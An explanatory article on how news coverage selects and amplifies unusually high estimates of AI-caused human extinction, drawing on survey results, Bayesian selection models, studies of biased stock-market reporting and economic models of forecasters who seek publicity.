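# How the media amplify alarming estimates of human extinction

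## What extinction probabilities are and who gives them

An extinction probability is someone's numerical estimate of the chance that humanity will die out, usually from a named cause and sometimes by a named date. People have made such estimates for nuclear war, engineered diseases and asteroids, but the ones now in the news mostly concern artificial intelligence. Anyone can give an estimate, whatever their expertise, and those who have include computer scientists, executives, professional forecasters and authors. Most of their figures are never repeated outside the survey or forum where they first appeared, though a few become famous.

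One famous estimate comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called a godfather of AI. He puts the danger at 10–20%, as Scribner reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), an explainer for the news site Axios. The figure is hard to use on its own. Readers also need to know what outcome it refers to, by when, whether Hinton assumes that AI companies carry on as they are or that governments rein them in, and how he arrived at it.

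Hinton has given probabilities for different outcomes. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), he spoke in 2023 of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophic consequences, and in October 2026 of a 10–20% chance of extinction over the coming decades. The horizon, the period that a probability covers, has changed too. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that the likely window for disaster had once seemed to be 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and was now perhaps ten or less, as 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). The same probability over a shorter horizon means a higher annual risk. If the risk is steady, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and 10% over fifty years is about 0.2%.

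An estimate can depend even more on the conditions it assumes. Someone who thinks AI would very probably kill everyone if companies raced ahead, but that governments will stop them, could honestly give a high number that assumes companies race ahead or a low one that doesn't.

Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such odds "is really just making a wild guess". When Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the figure rests on neither science nor research, Hinton replied that it was not a prediction but a way to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of rolling over. So the number is partly for emphasis, but not entirely, since Hinton also told the BBC that 1% would be a silly answer.

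### Extinction and its neighbours

Extinction means the death of all humans. An engineered virus that left no survivors anywhere would cause it.

An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. If AI systems permanently took over the economy and government, and people lived on with no say in what happened to them, that would be an existential catastrophe under most definitions, even if nobody died.

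A civilisational setback is a collapse that humanity survives and could recover from, such as a nuclear war that killed billions and wrecked industry for centuries. It would not be an existential catastrophe, even if it were the worst event in history.

People who give estimates often assign quite different odds to these outcomes. In a February 2026 survey of people who lead work on existential risk, one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humanity would permanently lose power. Other well-known estimates don't have a clearly defined outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale ...". Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited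 scientists alive, gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Neither phrase mentions extinction, and both could describe a lesser setback.

### Why nobody can score these forecasts

All of these are subjective probabilities, or degrees of belief. A person who gives 10% claims to be about as confident of the event as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Weather forecasters express degrees of belief too, but theirs can be checked. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of it. Individual forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and hundreds of days of scores are enough to distinguish skill from luck.

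With extinction there is only one trial, and one of its two results leaves nobody to do the scoring. Imagine that one estimator gives 10% for extinction by 2100, another gives 0.38%, and in 2100 people are still around. The first scores 0.01 and the second about 0.00001, so the second wins. But the lower number wins in every future that contains a scorer, whether or not it was the better judgement. Nor would survival settle much. It had a 90% chance on the first view and a 99.6% chance on the second, so it favours the second by a factor of only about 1.1. (An existential catastrophe with survivors would at least leave someone to keep score, but it would still be a single trial.)

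People instead look at an estimator's record on other questions. Superforecasters, for example, are people with outstanding results in forecasting contests. But those contests mostly concern events that are a few months or years away and neither very likely nor very unlikely, so skill at them may not carry over to rare events decades away. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, concede that they know of no unusual forecasting skill among the researchers they surveyed. They also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters asked the question. Respondents who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave far lower estimates.

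In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Amanda Shendruk (2026) concludes from this sort of evidence that the numbers are meaningless. Shendruk argues that a chance of rain is based on physics and long records, whereas an extinction estimate is "a hunch with a percent sign", backed only by the speaker's reputation. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, defends asking for guesses. Grace argues that they disprove a claim people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Grace also argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already relying on somebody's guess, usually an unstated one.

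Shendruk seems right about what the numbers are based on but wrong to conclude that they are meaningless. An estimate can be decent evidence of what a person believes even if it is poor evidence of what will happen. Stating it as a percentage makes readers more likely to mistake the person's belief for a reliable forecast.

### p(doom)

People who follow AI usually call such a figure p(doom), after the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. The term caught on in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two overlapping and largely online circles whose members like to put odds on their beliefs and took up the dangers of AI early. It then became common in the AI industry. In December 2023 the *New York Times* introduced it to a much larger public as "the morbid new statistic that is sweeping Silicon Valley", a description Shendruk disputes because p(doom) isn't a statistic.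 By September 2026, general news outlets were explaining the term to their readers. That month a researcher at Anthropic gave odds of more than 10%, and CBS News ran the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

The term never acquired a fixed meaning. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point and adds that there is no "objective" probability to check anyone's answer against. The term is therefore best defined loosely, as a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, with each user choosing the outcome and the time horizon.

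Journalists often list these figures together. Scribner's list runs from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, at 99.99%, to Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, who gives no number but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Shendruk's list includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at over 95%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI at "more than 0%". The lists differ slightly on Elon Musk, whom Scribner puts at around 20% and Shendruk at 10–30%.

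A list like this can't show whether any of the figures is typical, because the names weren't drawn at random. People are on it because they were already well known or because their estimates had already attracted notice. This kind of distortion is called a selection effect. To judge whether 20% is high or low, one needs a reference distribution, which is the spread of answers in a defined group, including the members who aren't well known.

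### What different groups answer

Several such distributions exist. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity and debated them before giving final answers. In autumn 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The February 2026 survey covered 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard talk about the book Soares co-wrote with Yudkowsky.

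| Date | Group | Number answering | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (dated) | Superforecasters in the tournament | 88 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| 2022 (dated) | AI specialists in the tournament | 29 | Same | 3% | – |
| 2022 (dated) | General existential-risk specialists in the tournament | 15 | Same | 4.75% | – |
| Autumn 2023 (dated) | Authors of AI papers (Grace and colleagues) | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
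| February 2026 | AI safety and existential-risk leaders | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
| March 2026 | Harvard audience, before the talk (Kestin and Soares) | 89 | As in 2023, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% band | 50.5% |

The median rises more than a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since only the tournament rows concern extinction alone, and part comes from the dates. But the tournament participants all answered the same question in the same year with the same background material, and the AI specialists' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. A journalist can therefore get a low or high number by choosing whom to call.

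The two highest rows come from groups that were clearly more likely to be concerned. One was a summit of people who work on preventing the danger, a career that people who think the danger is tiny rarely choose. Even there, the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The other was a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in the title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked about the same statement in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares name self-selection as a likely reason for their high figures, along with the "unimpeded" clause and the time that had passed since 2023.

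The survey of AI authors is the hardest to dismiss as a sample of people already worried about AI. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Only 15% of those invited took part, though Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. The respondents' expertise is more open to question, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

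Grace and colleagues worded the extinction question in three ways and randomly assigned each respondent one version. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5% and gave a mean of 14.4%. Specifying that the cause was a human failure to control AI raised the median to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large answers. If nine people say 5% and a tenth says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Both are correct summaries, but a writer who reports one without saying which, or who shortens the question to "extinction", as sometimes happens, gives readers a different impression of the same survey.

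Neither average shows how much respondents disagreed. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) calculated that the middle 90% of the AI authors' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have published and may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist.

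The older figures need replacing because AI has improved enormously since 2023, and researchers' views may well have shifted. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is only weak evidence of a shift. AI Impacts ran another round of its own survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace described the results as "coming soon", but they do not seem to have appeared. Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the human benchmark in November 2026.

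### The competition for attention

Competition for attention partly explains how one number from this wide spread becomes the one that everybody knows. People have time for only a fraction of what is published. News outlets compete for that time because they live on advertising and subscriptions, while authors and researchers compete for it to sell books or change policy. A single probability helps them because it is quick to produce and easy to repeat. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and set aside some $100,000 to pay those who answered, and the resulting medians and means take a paragraph to explain. An interviewee can give a p(doom) in a few seconds. It fits in a headline, a post or a row of a table, and other people can quote it without having read anything else the estimator wrote. Stating the outcome, the time horizon and the conditions takes a sentence each, and some readers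 stop reading with every extra sentence.

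## Why unusual estimates are more likely to be reported

A newspaper can accurately quote every estimate it prints and still mislead readers about what estimators think. Readers see only the figures that editors choose to print, and if editors prefer striking figures, the printed ones will be more striking than the rest.

### News and statistics

Journalists have an old saying that a dog biting a man isn't news but a man biting a dog is. *Man-Bites-Dog Business Cycles* (Nimark, 2013) turns this saying into an economic model, which starts from the difference between news and statistics. A government office publishes the unemployment rate on a fixed date, whatever the rate is. An editor decides whether to run a story after learning what happened, so the fact that the story ran is evidence about the event. Nimark's example is Movers, a Bloomberg Television segment about the few stocks whose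 prices changed most that day. Anyone who hears that a company is on Movers can guess that its share price rose or fell sharply before hearing by how much.

A single scientist's p(doom) makes headlines because it is newsworthy. The median of a large survey avoids this selection effect if the researchers would have published it whether it was alarming or dull.

Nimark wrote about productivity and prices, but the same reasoning works for extinction estimates. Say that f(x) is the share of estimators whose estimate is x, and that r(x) is the chance that the media report an estimate of x. Nimark calls reporting "man-bites-dog" if rarer values always have the better chance, so that whenever f(x′) is less than f(x″), r(x′) is greater than r(x″). By Bayes' rule, the estimates that readers see have the distribution

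g(x) = r(x) f(x) / R

where R is the overall share of estimates that the media report, and is only there to make the shares add up to 1. Unless r is the same for every x, the distribution that readers see (g) differs from the true one (f).

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 researchers put the risk of extinction below 10% and the other 200 put it at 10% or more. If the press quotes 2% of the first group and 20% of the second, it will report 16 low estimates and 40 high ones. Someone who follows the news closely would then find that 71% of the researchers quoted gave 10% or more, although only 20% of all the researchers did.

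A reader can correct for this by dividing the number of reported estimates in each group by the chance that an estimate in that group is reported. Here 16 divided by 0.02 gives 800 low estimates, and 40 divided by 0.2 gives 200 high ones, which is the original split. To find the split, the reader needs only the ratio of the two chances. If high estimates are ten times as likely to make the news, dividing the 40 to 16 odds among the quoted researchers by ten gives odds of 1 to 4.

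But readers don't know the ratio. A reader who guessed 3 instead of 10 would conclude that 45% of researchers gave an estimate of 10% or more, and one who guessed 30 would conclude that 8% did. The method also fails if the press never quotes some kinds of estimate, because reweighting can't recover them. The correction is therefore mostly useful for showing how little a few quotations can establish, and a survey that counts everyone's answers is a far better guide to what researchers think.

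If you have never come across a particular researcher's estimate, that is also slight evidence that the estimate is ordinary. In the example, the press never mentions 944 of the researchers, and 17% of them gave estimates of 10% or more, compared with 20% of the whole group.

The people in Nimark's model know how editors choose stories and allow for it perfectly. Even so, a vague report can leave them less certain than no report at all. They infer from it that something unusual has probably happened, which widens the range of possibilities, and a vague enough report doesn't narrow that range by as much as it widened it. In the version that Nimark works out in full, the unknown quantity has variance σ² without a report and a larger variance, γσ², with one. A report then increases uncertainty if the variance of its error is more than σ²/(1 − 1/γ). A headline about a famous scientist's "high"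 odds of "doom" might well be that vague.

The model had only qualified success in explaining booms and recessions. In the version that fitted American data best, the public signal arrived every quarter, even when the news was ordinary. But the formula for g(x) is just Bayes' rule, and it holds whenever the content of news affects its chance of being reported.

### The highest of several answers

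In a crude model of selection, an outlet asks n people for their p(doom) and prints the highest answer. Let F(x) be the share of the group who would answer x or less. The printed figure is x or less only if all n answers are, which has probability F(x)^n if the answers are independent.

Suppose 48% of a group would put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. A reporter asks five members of the group, chosen at random, and prints the highest answer. The chance that all five say less than 10% is 0.52^5, or about 4%, so the chance that the printed figure is at least 10% is about 96%. Half the time, the printed figure will be above the group's 87th percentile, because the chance that all five answers fall below that percentile is 0.87^5, or about one half.

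| People asked | Chance that the highest answer is at least 10% | Where the typical highest answer falls in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 50th percentile |
| 2 | 73% | 71st percentile |
| 5 | 96% | 87th percentile |
| 10 | 99.9% | 93rd percentile |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 99th percentile |

An outlet that wanted to reassure its readers could ring the same five people and print the lowest answer instead, also quoted word for word. The chance that the printed figure would be 10% or more would then be 0.48^5, or about 2.5%.

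This is a special case of the earlier formula. The outlet prints an answer of x only if the other n − 1 answers are lower, so, ignoring ties, r(x) is F(x)^(n−1). With five people, an answer at the 50th percentile has about a 6% chance of being printed, while one at the 90th percentile has about a 66% chance.

A reader who somehow knew that a figure was the highest of five should therefore treat it as a very rough guide to the group's 87th percentile. Nine times in ten, the highest of five answers falls between the 55th and 99th percentiles.

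All this assumes, not quite realistically, that the outlet picks people at random from the group, that their answers are independent, and that it always prints the highest. People who work together read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so their answers tend to be similar. If all five always agreed, the chance of printing 10% or more would drop back to 48%, the same as when asking one person. Editors also care about who is speaking, and some like to quote a sceptic for balance. An outlet that printed the highest answer half the time and a random one otherwise would print 10% or more about 72% of the time. On the other hand, a reporter who starts by calling people known to be worried could get a high figure from the first call.

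An outlet can also have many more than five estimates to choose from. If researchers are already posting their estimates online, the outlet doesn't have to interview anybody, and n is the number of estimates the editor has seen.

Chahrour, Nimark and Pitschner (2021), in *Sectoral Media Focus and Aggregate Fluctuations*, proved a more general result. In their model of an economy, the media report accurately, but only on the few industries with the most extreme changes in productivity. If the number of reports stays fixed while the number of industries grows, the reported changes become more extreme, even though the typical industry's change is no bigger. They illustrate this with one report and either 30 or 80 industries. Under their assumptions (independent changes that follow a normal distribution), the typical reported change is about 2.3 standard deviations from the average with 30 industries,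 and about 2.6 with 80. They also proved that if the media always report the worst news, the average report gets worse as the number of industries grows.

If more people publish a p(doom) each year, the highest published figure will tend to rise even if nobody changes their mind. Rising figures in the headlines therefore wouldn't by themselves show that researchers are becoming more worried.

The same model also has a reassuring implication, because if the media always report the most extreme estimate, the ones they leave out can't be more extreme. A reader who trusted an outlet to print the highest of five estimates, and saw 8%, could conclude that the other four were no higher. But readers rarely have good reason to trust that an outlet selects estimates this consistently.

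Firms in the model do have that trust. They understand exactly how the media select industries to report on, but still hire too many or too few workers because the reports cover only a few unrepresentative industries. When Chahrour and colleagues fitted the model to the American economy, the variance of total output was about one and a half times as large with newsworthy reports as with reports on industries picked at random. They suggest that something like this happened in the recession of 2008–2009. According to Nordmedia Network's *Editorial Choices Can Impact the Amplitude of Business Cycles*, American media concentrated on car makers and banks, which were in trouble, and neglected industries that were doing relatively well. The simulation can't prove that this coverage deepened the recession, but it shows how accurate reports could have deepened it.

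### Big news or bad news

Measuring selective reporting directly requires a record of what the media left out. Stock market data provide one, since anyone can look up how the market moved on days the news skipped. *Stock Market Performance in the Media* (Ciccone and Rusche, 2026) uses this record to study Germany's most-watched nightly news programme, on the public channel ZDF. Research assistants watched 1,846 broadcasts from 2017 to 2024, each with a live segment of about a minute and a half from the Frankfurt stock exchange. The presenter gave the day's change in the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 29% of the broadcasts.

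Over those eight years the DAX rose by 78%, from 11,481 points to about 20,000, or about 4 points a day. It fell by an average of 10.5 points on days when the programme reported the change, and rose by an average of 10 on days when it didn't. A viewer who added up only the reported changes would have thought that the DAX had fallen by about half, to 5,845 points.

The programme clearly preferred big changes, both rises and falls, so negativity bias, journalists' preference for bad news over good news of the same size, is not the whole explanation. Ciccone and Rusche did find some negativity bias. A fall that was 10 points bigger was 1.5 percentage points more likely to make the programme, while a rise that was 10 points bigger was only 1.1 percentage points more likely to, though the difference between those two effects is on the edge of statistical significance.

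They then simulated a programme with no negativity bias, which treated a fall and a rise of the same size alike. The gap between reported and unreported days shrank from about 20 points to about 10, so roughly half of the gap would have existed even if the journalists had not favoured bad news.

This happens because daily changes in share prices are skewed. Very large changes tend to be falls, while gains come more from small rises, so a programme that skips small changes unintentionally leaves out much of the good news. When Ciccone and Rusche varied the skew in further simulations, keeping the average and overall spread the same, the distortion grew roughly in line with the skew.

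The preference for big changes was just as strong when Ciccone and Rusche excluded the largest 5% of movements, and it remained after they controlled for interest-rate decisions and other economic news. When movements are measured in percentages instead of points, the preference explains 42% of the gap. The detailed results come from a single programme, but online coverage in six countries has a similar slant. The main index rose in all six, but the average daily change was negative in every one when weighted by the number of articles about it. Ciccone and Rusche don't try to explain why journalists prefer large movements, which could be habit or a belief about what viewers want. ZDF changed the segment's format in 2025, after learning of the findings.

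Extinction estimates are also skewed, and much more so. They can't go below zero, and most are close to it, but there is a long tail of high estimates. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the median was 5%, so an answer could be at most 5 percentage points below the median but up to 95 above it.

A preference for surprising estimates is very hard to distinguish from a preference for frightening ones. Suppose nine people answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 80%. An editor who likes surprises would look for the answers furthest from the median in either direction, while an editor who likes frightening readers would look for the highest. Both would choose 80% first, then 30%, then 15%. With the DAX, researchers can compare a fall of 150 points with a rise of 150 points and see which one the programme was more likely to report. They can't do the same with an estimate of 80%, which is 75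 points above the median of 5%, because an estimate 75 points below the median would be negative.

One could instead compare estimates by their odds. An estimate of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 95% is odds of 19 to 1, which is 361 times higher. Odds 361 times lower than 1 to 19 correspond to an estimate of about 0.015%. On this scale, an outlet that prefers unusual estimates but has no preference for bad news should be as keen to quote someone who says 0.015% as someone who says 95%. But few readers would feel much difference between 0.015% and 0.5%, so editors may not find such a low number surprising. If the press quotes only the 95% estimate, the reason could therefore be a preference for either unusual estimates or bad news.

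News coverage may be full of high figures because journalists usually report whatever stands out, and on human extinction nearly everything that stands out is alarming. The high figures therefore don't prove that journalists want to scare people, though readers get the same false impression whether or not they do.

### What audiences respond to

Editors might choose alarming figures because they think audiences want them. Several experiments have examined whether people prefer negative news, but none tested extinction figures.

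The best-known evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, a website that helped pioneer clickbait. Between 2013 and 2015, it routinely showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these tests, with about 54,000 headlines that visitors saw 205 million times in total. They used a standard dictionary to count positive and negative words. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful".

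Each negative word in a headline of average length, about 15 words, raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so if a million people saw a headline, one negative word would add about 320 clicks to the usual 13,900. That could matter to a site that depends on clicks, but the effect is small.

The finding has held up well when rechecked. Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the Upworthy archive, reported that a technical fault had probably spoiled random assignment in some tests, putting 22% of the archive in doubt. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, had two AI language models judge the meaning of each headline instead of counting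 words. With this method, negative headlines still attracted more clicks, but positive ones no longer attracted fewer.

Robertson and colleagues also expected headlines with more fear words to get more clicks, but they got slightly fewer. Headlines with more sad words got slightly more, and anger words had no clear effect. The Upworthy data are therefore evidence against the idea that extinction headlines draw more readers, but only if those headlines work like other frightening ones. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing, unlike clicking, is public.

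The headline tests also compared different headlines for the same story, whereas an editor deciding whose estimate to report is choosing between stories. Upworthy's readers may not be typical, because they had chosen a site that promoted itself as a source of positive news.

Unusual estimates probably aren't more likely to be reported. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 headline tests on 398 news platforms around the world. It found no effect of negative wording on average, but very large differences between platforms. In follow-up experiments with 8,369 people, the effect depended on what readers wanted. People looking for credible information tended to see negative wording as an attempt to manipulate them and engaged with it less, even when the topic was important. People reading for enjoyment sometimes found the same wording more appealing.

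The 398 platforms are a better guide to news in general than a single website. Negative wording seems to attract readers at some outlets and backfire at others. An alarming p(doom) might likewise bring readers to an entertainment site but reduce readers' trust in a serious newspaper.

In *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) measured how the bodies of 1,156 people in 17 countries reacted to BBC reports. Each person watched five international stories and two local ones, on subjects that The Psychologist described as ranging from a war crimes investigation to gorillas returning to the wild. Sensors recorded how much the viewers' skin conducted electricity, which increases with arousal, and how much their heart rate varied. On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative stories.

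The effect on skin conductance was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries, though, and individuals varied so much that the researchers concluded there was also a large audience for positive news, according to the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*.

*Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment in the Netherlands, with 97 people and four of the original clips. The effect on skin conductance was less than half the original size (0.019 against 0.042, in standardised units) and wasn't statistically significant. It also didn't differ significantly from the original effect, so the two results are compatible. The Dutch viewers frowned more at the negative clips but rated the positive ones as more arousing. FORRT, an open-science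 group that keeps an atlas of replications, lists this one as "successful", which seems too favourable given that the main test found no significant effect.

A stronger bodily reaction to a news report doesn't show that people prefer to watch it. The participants had to watch whatever the researchers showed them, and someone who sweats more during a report on a famine might well choose the one about gorillas next time.

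These studies are all about audiences. *How an Attention Economy Affects News Headlines* (Nickl, Hills and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) also studied headline writers, in an experiment where some of the 1,495 participants wrote headlines and others chose what to read. Paying for clicks made the headlines less complete and a worse match for their stories. To the researchers' surprise, it did not affect how negative the headlines were.

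Real headlines have become more negative over time at both quality newspapers and tabloids, according to the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*. Nickl thinks this happened because people increasingly use wording that does well, sometimes without noticing, and not because editors decided on it. The experiment may have been too short for that to happen, or its writers may have had too little feedback to learn from.

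For extinction estimates, the finding about incomplete headlines may matter more than the one about negativity, because headline writers can easily leave out an estimate's time horizon and conditions.

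## How the reward for publicity can change the estimate itself

Selective reporting would mislead readers even if every estimator were honest. But estimators can see which figures make headlines, and those who gain from attention have a reason to adjust their own estimates. Economists have studied this problem for decades in people who forecast growth and interest rates. Those forecasters find out within months whether they were right, so their behaviour is much easier to check than that of people who forecast extinction.

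### Forecasters who agree but say different things

The best-known model comes from *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1999), by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In the model, each firm employs one forecaster. The forecasters all have the same information, agree on how likely every possible growth rate is, and know what the others will forecast. Each announces a single number, x, and their employers pay them once the official figure comes out.

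A firm benefits from its forecaster in two ways. An accurate forecast helps it plan, and a forecast that turns out exactly right gets it into the newspapers, although it must share that attention with any other firm that made the same forecast. A forecaster's expected pay is

w* − s(μ − x)² + bP · f(x)/n(x)

Here w* is a base wage, and μ is the average of the possible growth rates, weighted by how likely they are. The penalty for inaccuracy is s times the square of the distance between x and μ, so straying by two percentage points costs four times as much as straying by one. P is what the publicity is worth to the firm, and b is how much of that the forecaster receives as a bonus. f(x) is the chance that x turns out to be right, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who say x.

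If forecasters are rewarded only for accuracy, b is zero and the last term vanishes. Each forecaster then does best by reporting μ, which makes the penalty zero, so all the forecasts are identical.

If forecasters are paid only for publicity, s is zero and each looks for the number with the highest f(x)/n(x). Suppose that 100 forecasters all think growth has a 40% chance of being 3%, a 20% chance each of being 2% or 4%, and a 10% chance each of being 1% or 5%. If they all said 3%, each would have a 40% chance of winning a hundredth of the prize P, or 0.4% of P on average. Anyone who switched to 5% would have only a 10% chance of being right but would keep the whole prize, and so could expect 10% of P. Forecasters would keep switching until no number paid better than any other. That happens when 40 people say 3%, 20 each say 2% and 4%, and 10 each say 1% and 5%, and everyone can expect 1%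 of P. In general n(x) = N·f(x), where N is the number of forecasters, so the spread of forecasts matches the probabilities they all agree on.

When both accuracy and publicity pay, the result lies in between:

n(x) = P·f(x) / (k + r(x − μ)²)

where r is s/b, the weight on accuracy relative to publicity, and k takes whatever value makes the forecasters add up to N. The table continues the example, with r equal to 2k in the middle case.

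| Growth forecast | Chance of being right | Forecasters if only accuracy pays | If both pay | If only publicity pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2% | 20% | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| 3% | 40% | 100 | 72 | 40 |
| 4% | 20% | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 2 | 10 |

The economists would all believe the same thing, but someone who read the forecasts in the last column would think they were deeply divided, with some expecting a boom and others near-stagnation.

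Publicity doesn't bias the average in this example, because whenever too many people choose high numbers, the low ones become more rewarding and some people switch. Laster and colleagues show that this holds exactly if the chances are symmetric around μ, and roughly if they are nearly symmetric. They also show that if some employers care more about publicity than others, their forecasters will choose the numbers furthest from the middle.

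### Who strayed from the consensus

To test that last prediction, they used Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a newsletter that publishes the growth forecasts of named firms. They collected the 1,197 forecasts for the coming year from its December issues between 1976 and 1995. They couldn't see how firms paid their forecasters, so they guessed each firm's incentives from its type of business. A manufacturer uses a forecast mainly to plan production and should care about accuracy, while an independent consultant needs clients and should care a lot about being noticed.

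The guesses were right. On average, forecasters at industrial corporations were 0.37 percentage points from the consensus (the average forecast), those at banks were 0.41 points away, and independent forecasters were 0.82 points away. The independent forecasters were sometimes above the consensus and sometimes below it, so as a group they were neither optimists nor pessimists.

Straying from the consensus also made forecasts less accurate. Anyone who cared only about accuracy could have copied the consensus, which was more accurate over the whole period than all but one of the 38 firms with long records. Its typical error was 22% smaller than the average firm's.

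*Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) found a similar pattern in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economists, which prints their names. Economists whose firms were named after them made interest-rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than those of other economists.

These results don't prove that the wish for publicity changed anyone's forecast, because people with unusual opinions may be more likely to work independently. When Mitchell and Pearce allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the differences between industries were no longer statistically significant. Few of the economists changed industry, so the data can't reliably separate the effect of the job from the character of the person who chose it. Overconfidence among independent forecasters could also explain the results.

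One way to separate these explanations is to compare named forecasts with anonymous ones, as *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) does using two surveys. If publicity caused the spread among forecasts, the anonymous ones should have been closer together, but they were slightly further apart. This is only weak evidence against the publicity theory, because people in the industry say that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for publication.

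The same researchers also estimated how much weight forecasters in Business Week's annual survey gave to what they knew or believed that others didn't. The forecasters gave it a weight of 0.27, about twice the 0.13 that would have made their forecasts most accurate. So forecasters seem to exaggerate their differences from the consensus, but it isn't clear how much of this is deliberate.

### When nobody finds out who was right

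What follows about extinction is an inference from the model, and the growth data don't test it.

In the model, publicity goes to the forecaster who proves right, but nobody could receive it for correctly predicting extinction. There is also almost no penalty for inaccuracy, since survival would barely count against an estimate of 10%. A growth forecast of 3%, as in the model, can turn out to be exactly right, but a 10% estimate of extinction can't, because extinction either happens or doesn't.

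If being right were the only way to get publicity, the model by Laster and colleagues would give extinction estimators no reason to exaggerate. But people can also get attention by saying something striking. Laster and colleagues call this the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card index in which journalists kept their contacts. A forecaster who is always gloomy is useful to a reporter who needs a gloomy view, whether or not the forecasts prove right. Laster and colleagues describe the idea only briefly and don't include it in their model.

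The Rolodex hypothesis fits extinction much better than the original model. The expected reward then becomes something like w* + bA(x), where A(x) is the attention that an estimate of x attracts as soon as it appears. The reward can include book sales, donations or influence over policy, so it covers people who exaggerate a danger they believe is real so that others will take it seriously.

The missing f(x) matters a great deal because it keeps forecasters in the original model from making absurd predictions. Few people would forecast growth of 15%, since they would almost certainly get nothing for it. Someone estimating extinction risk needs only an audience that finds the number interesting to be rewarded. An economist can also stand out by predicting either a boom or a slump, whereas nearly all the extinction estimates that stand out are high. If people adjust their estimates to get attention,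 the average will probably rise.

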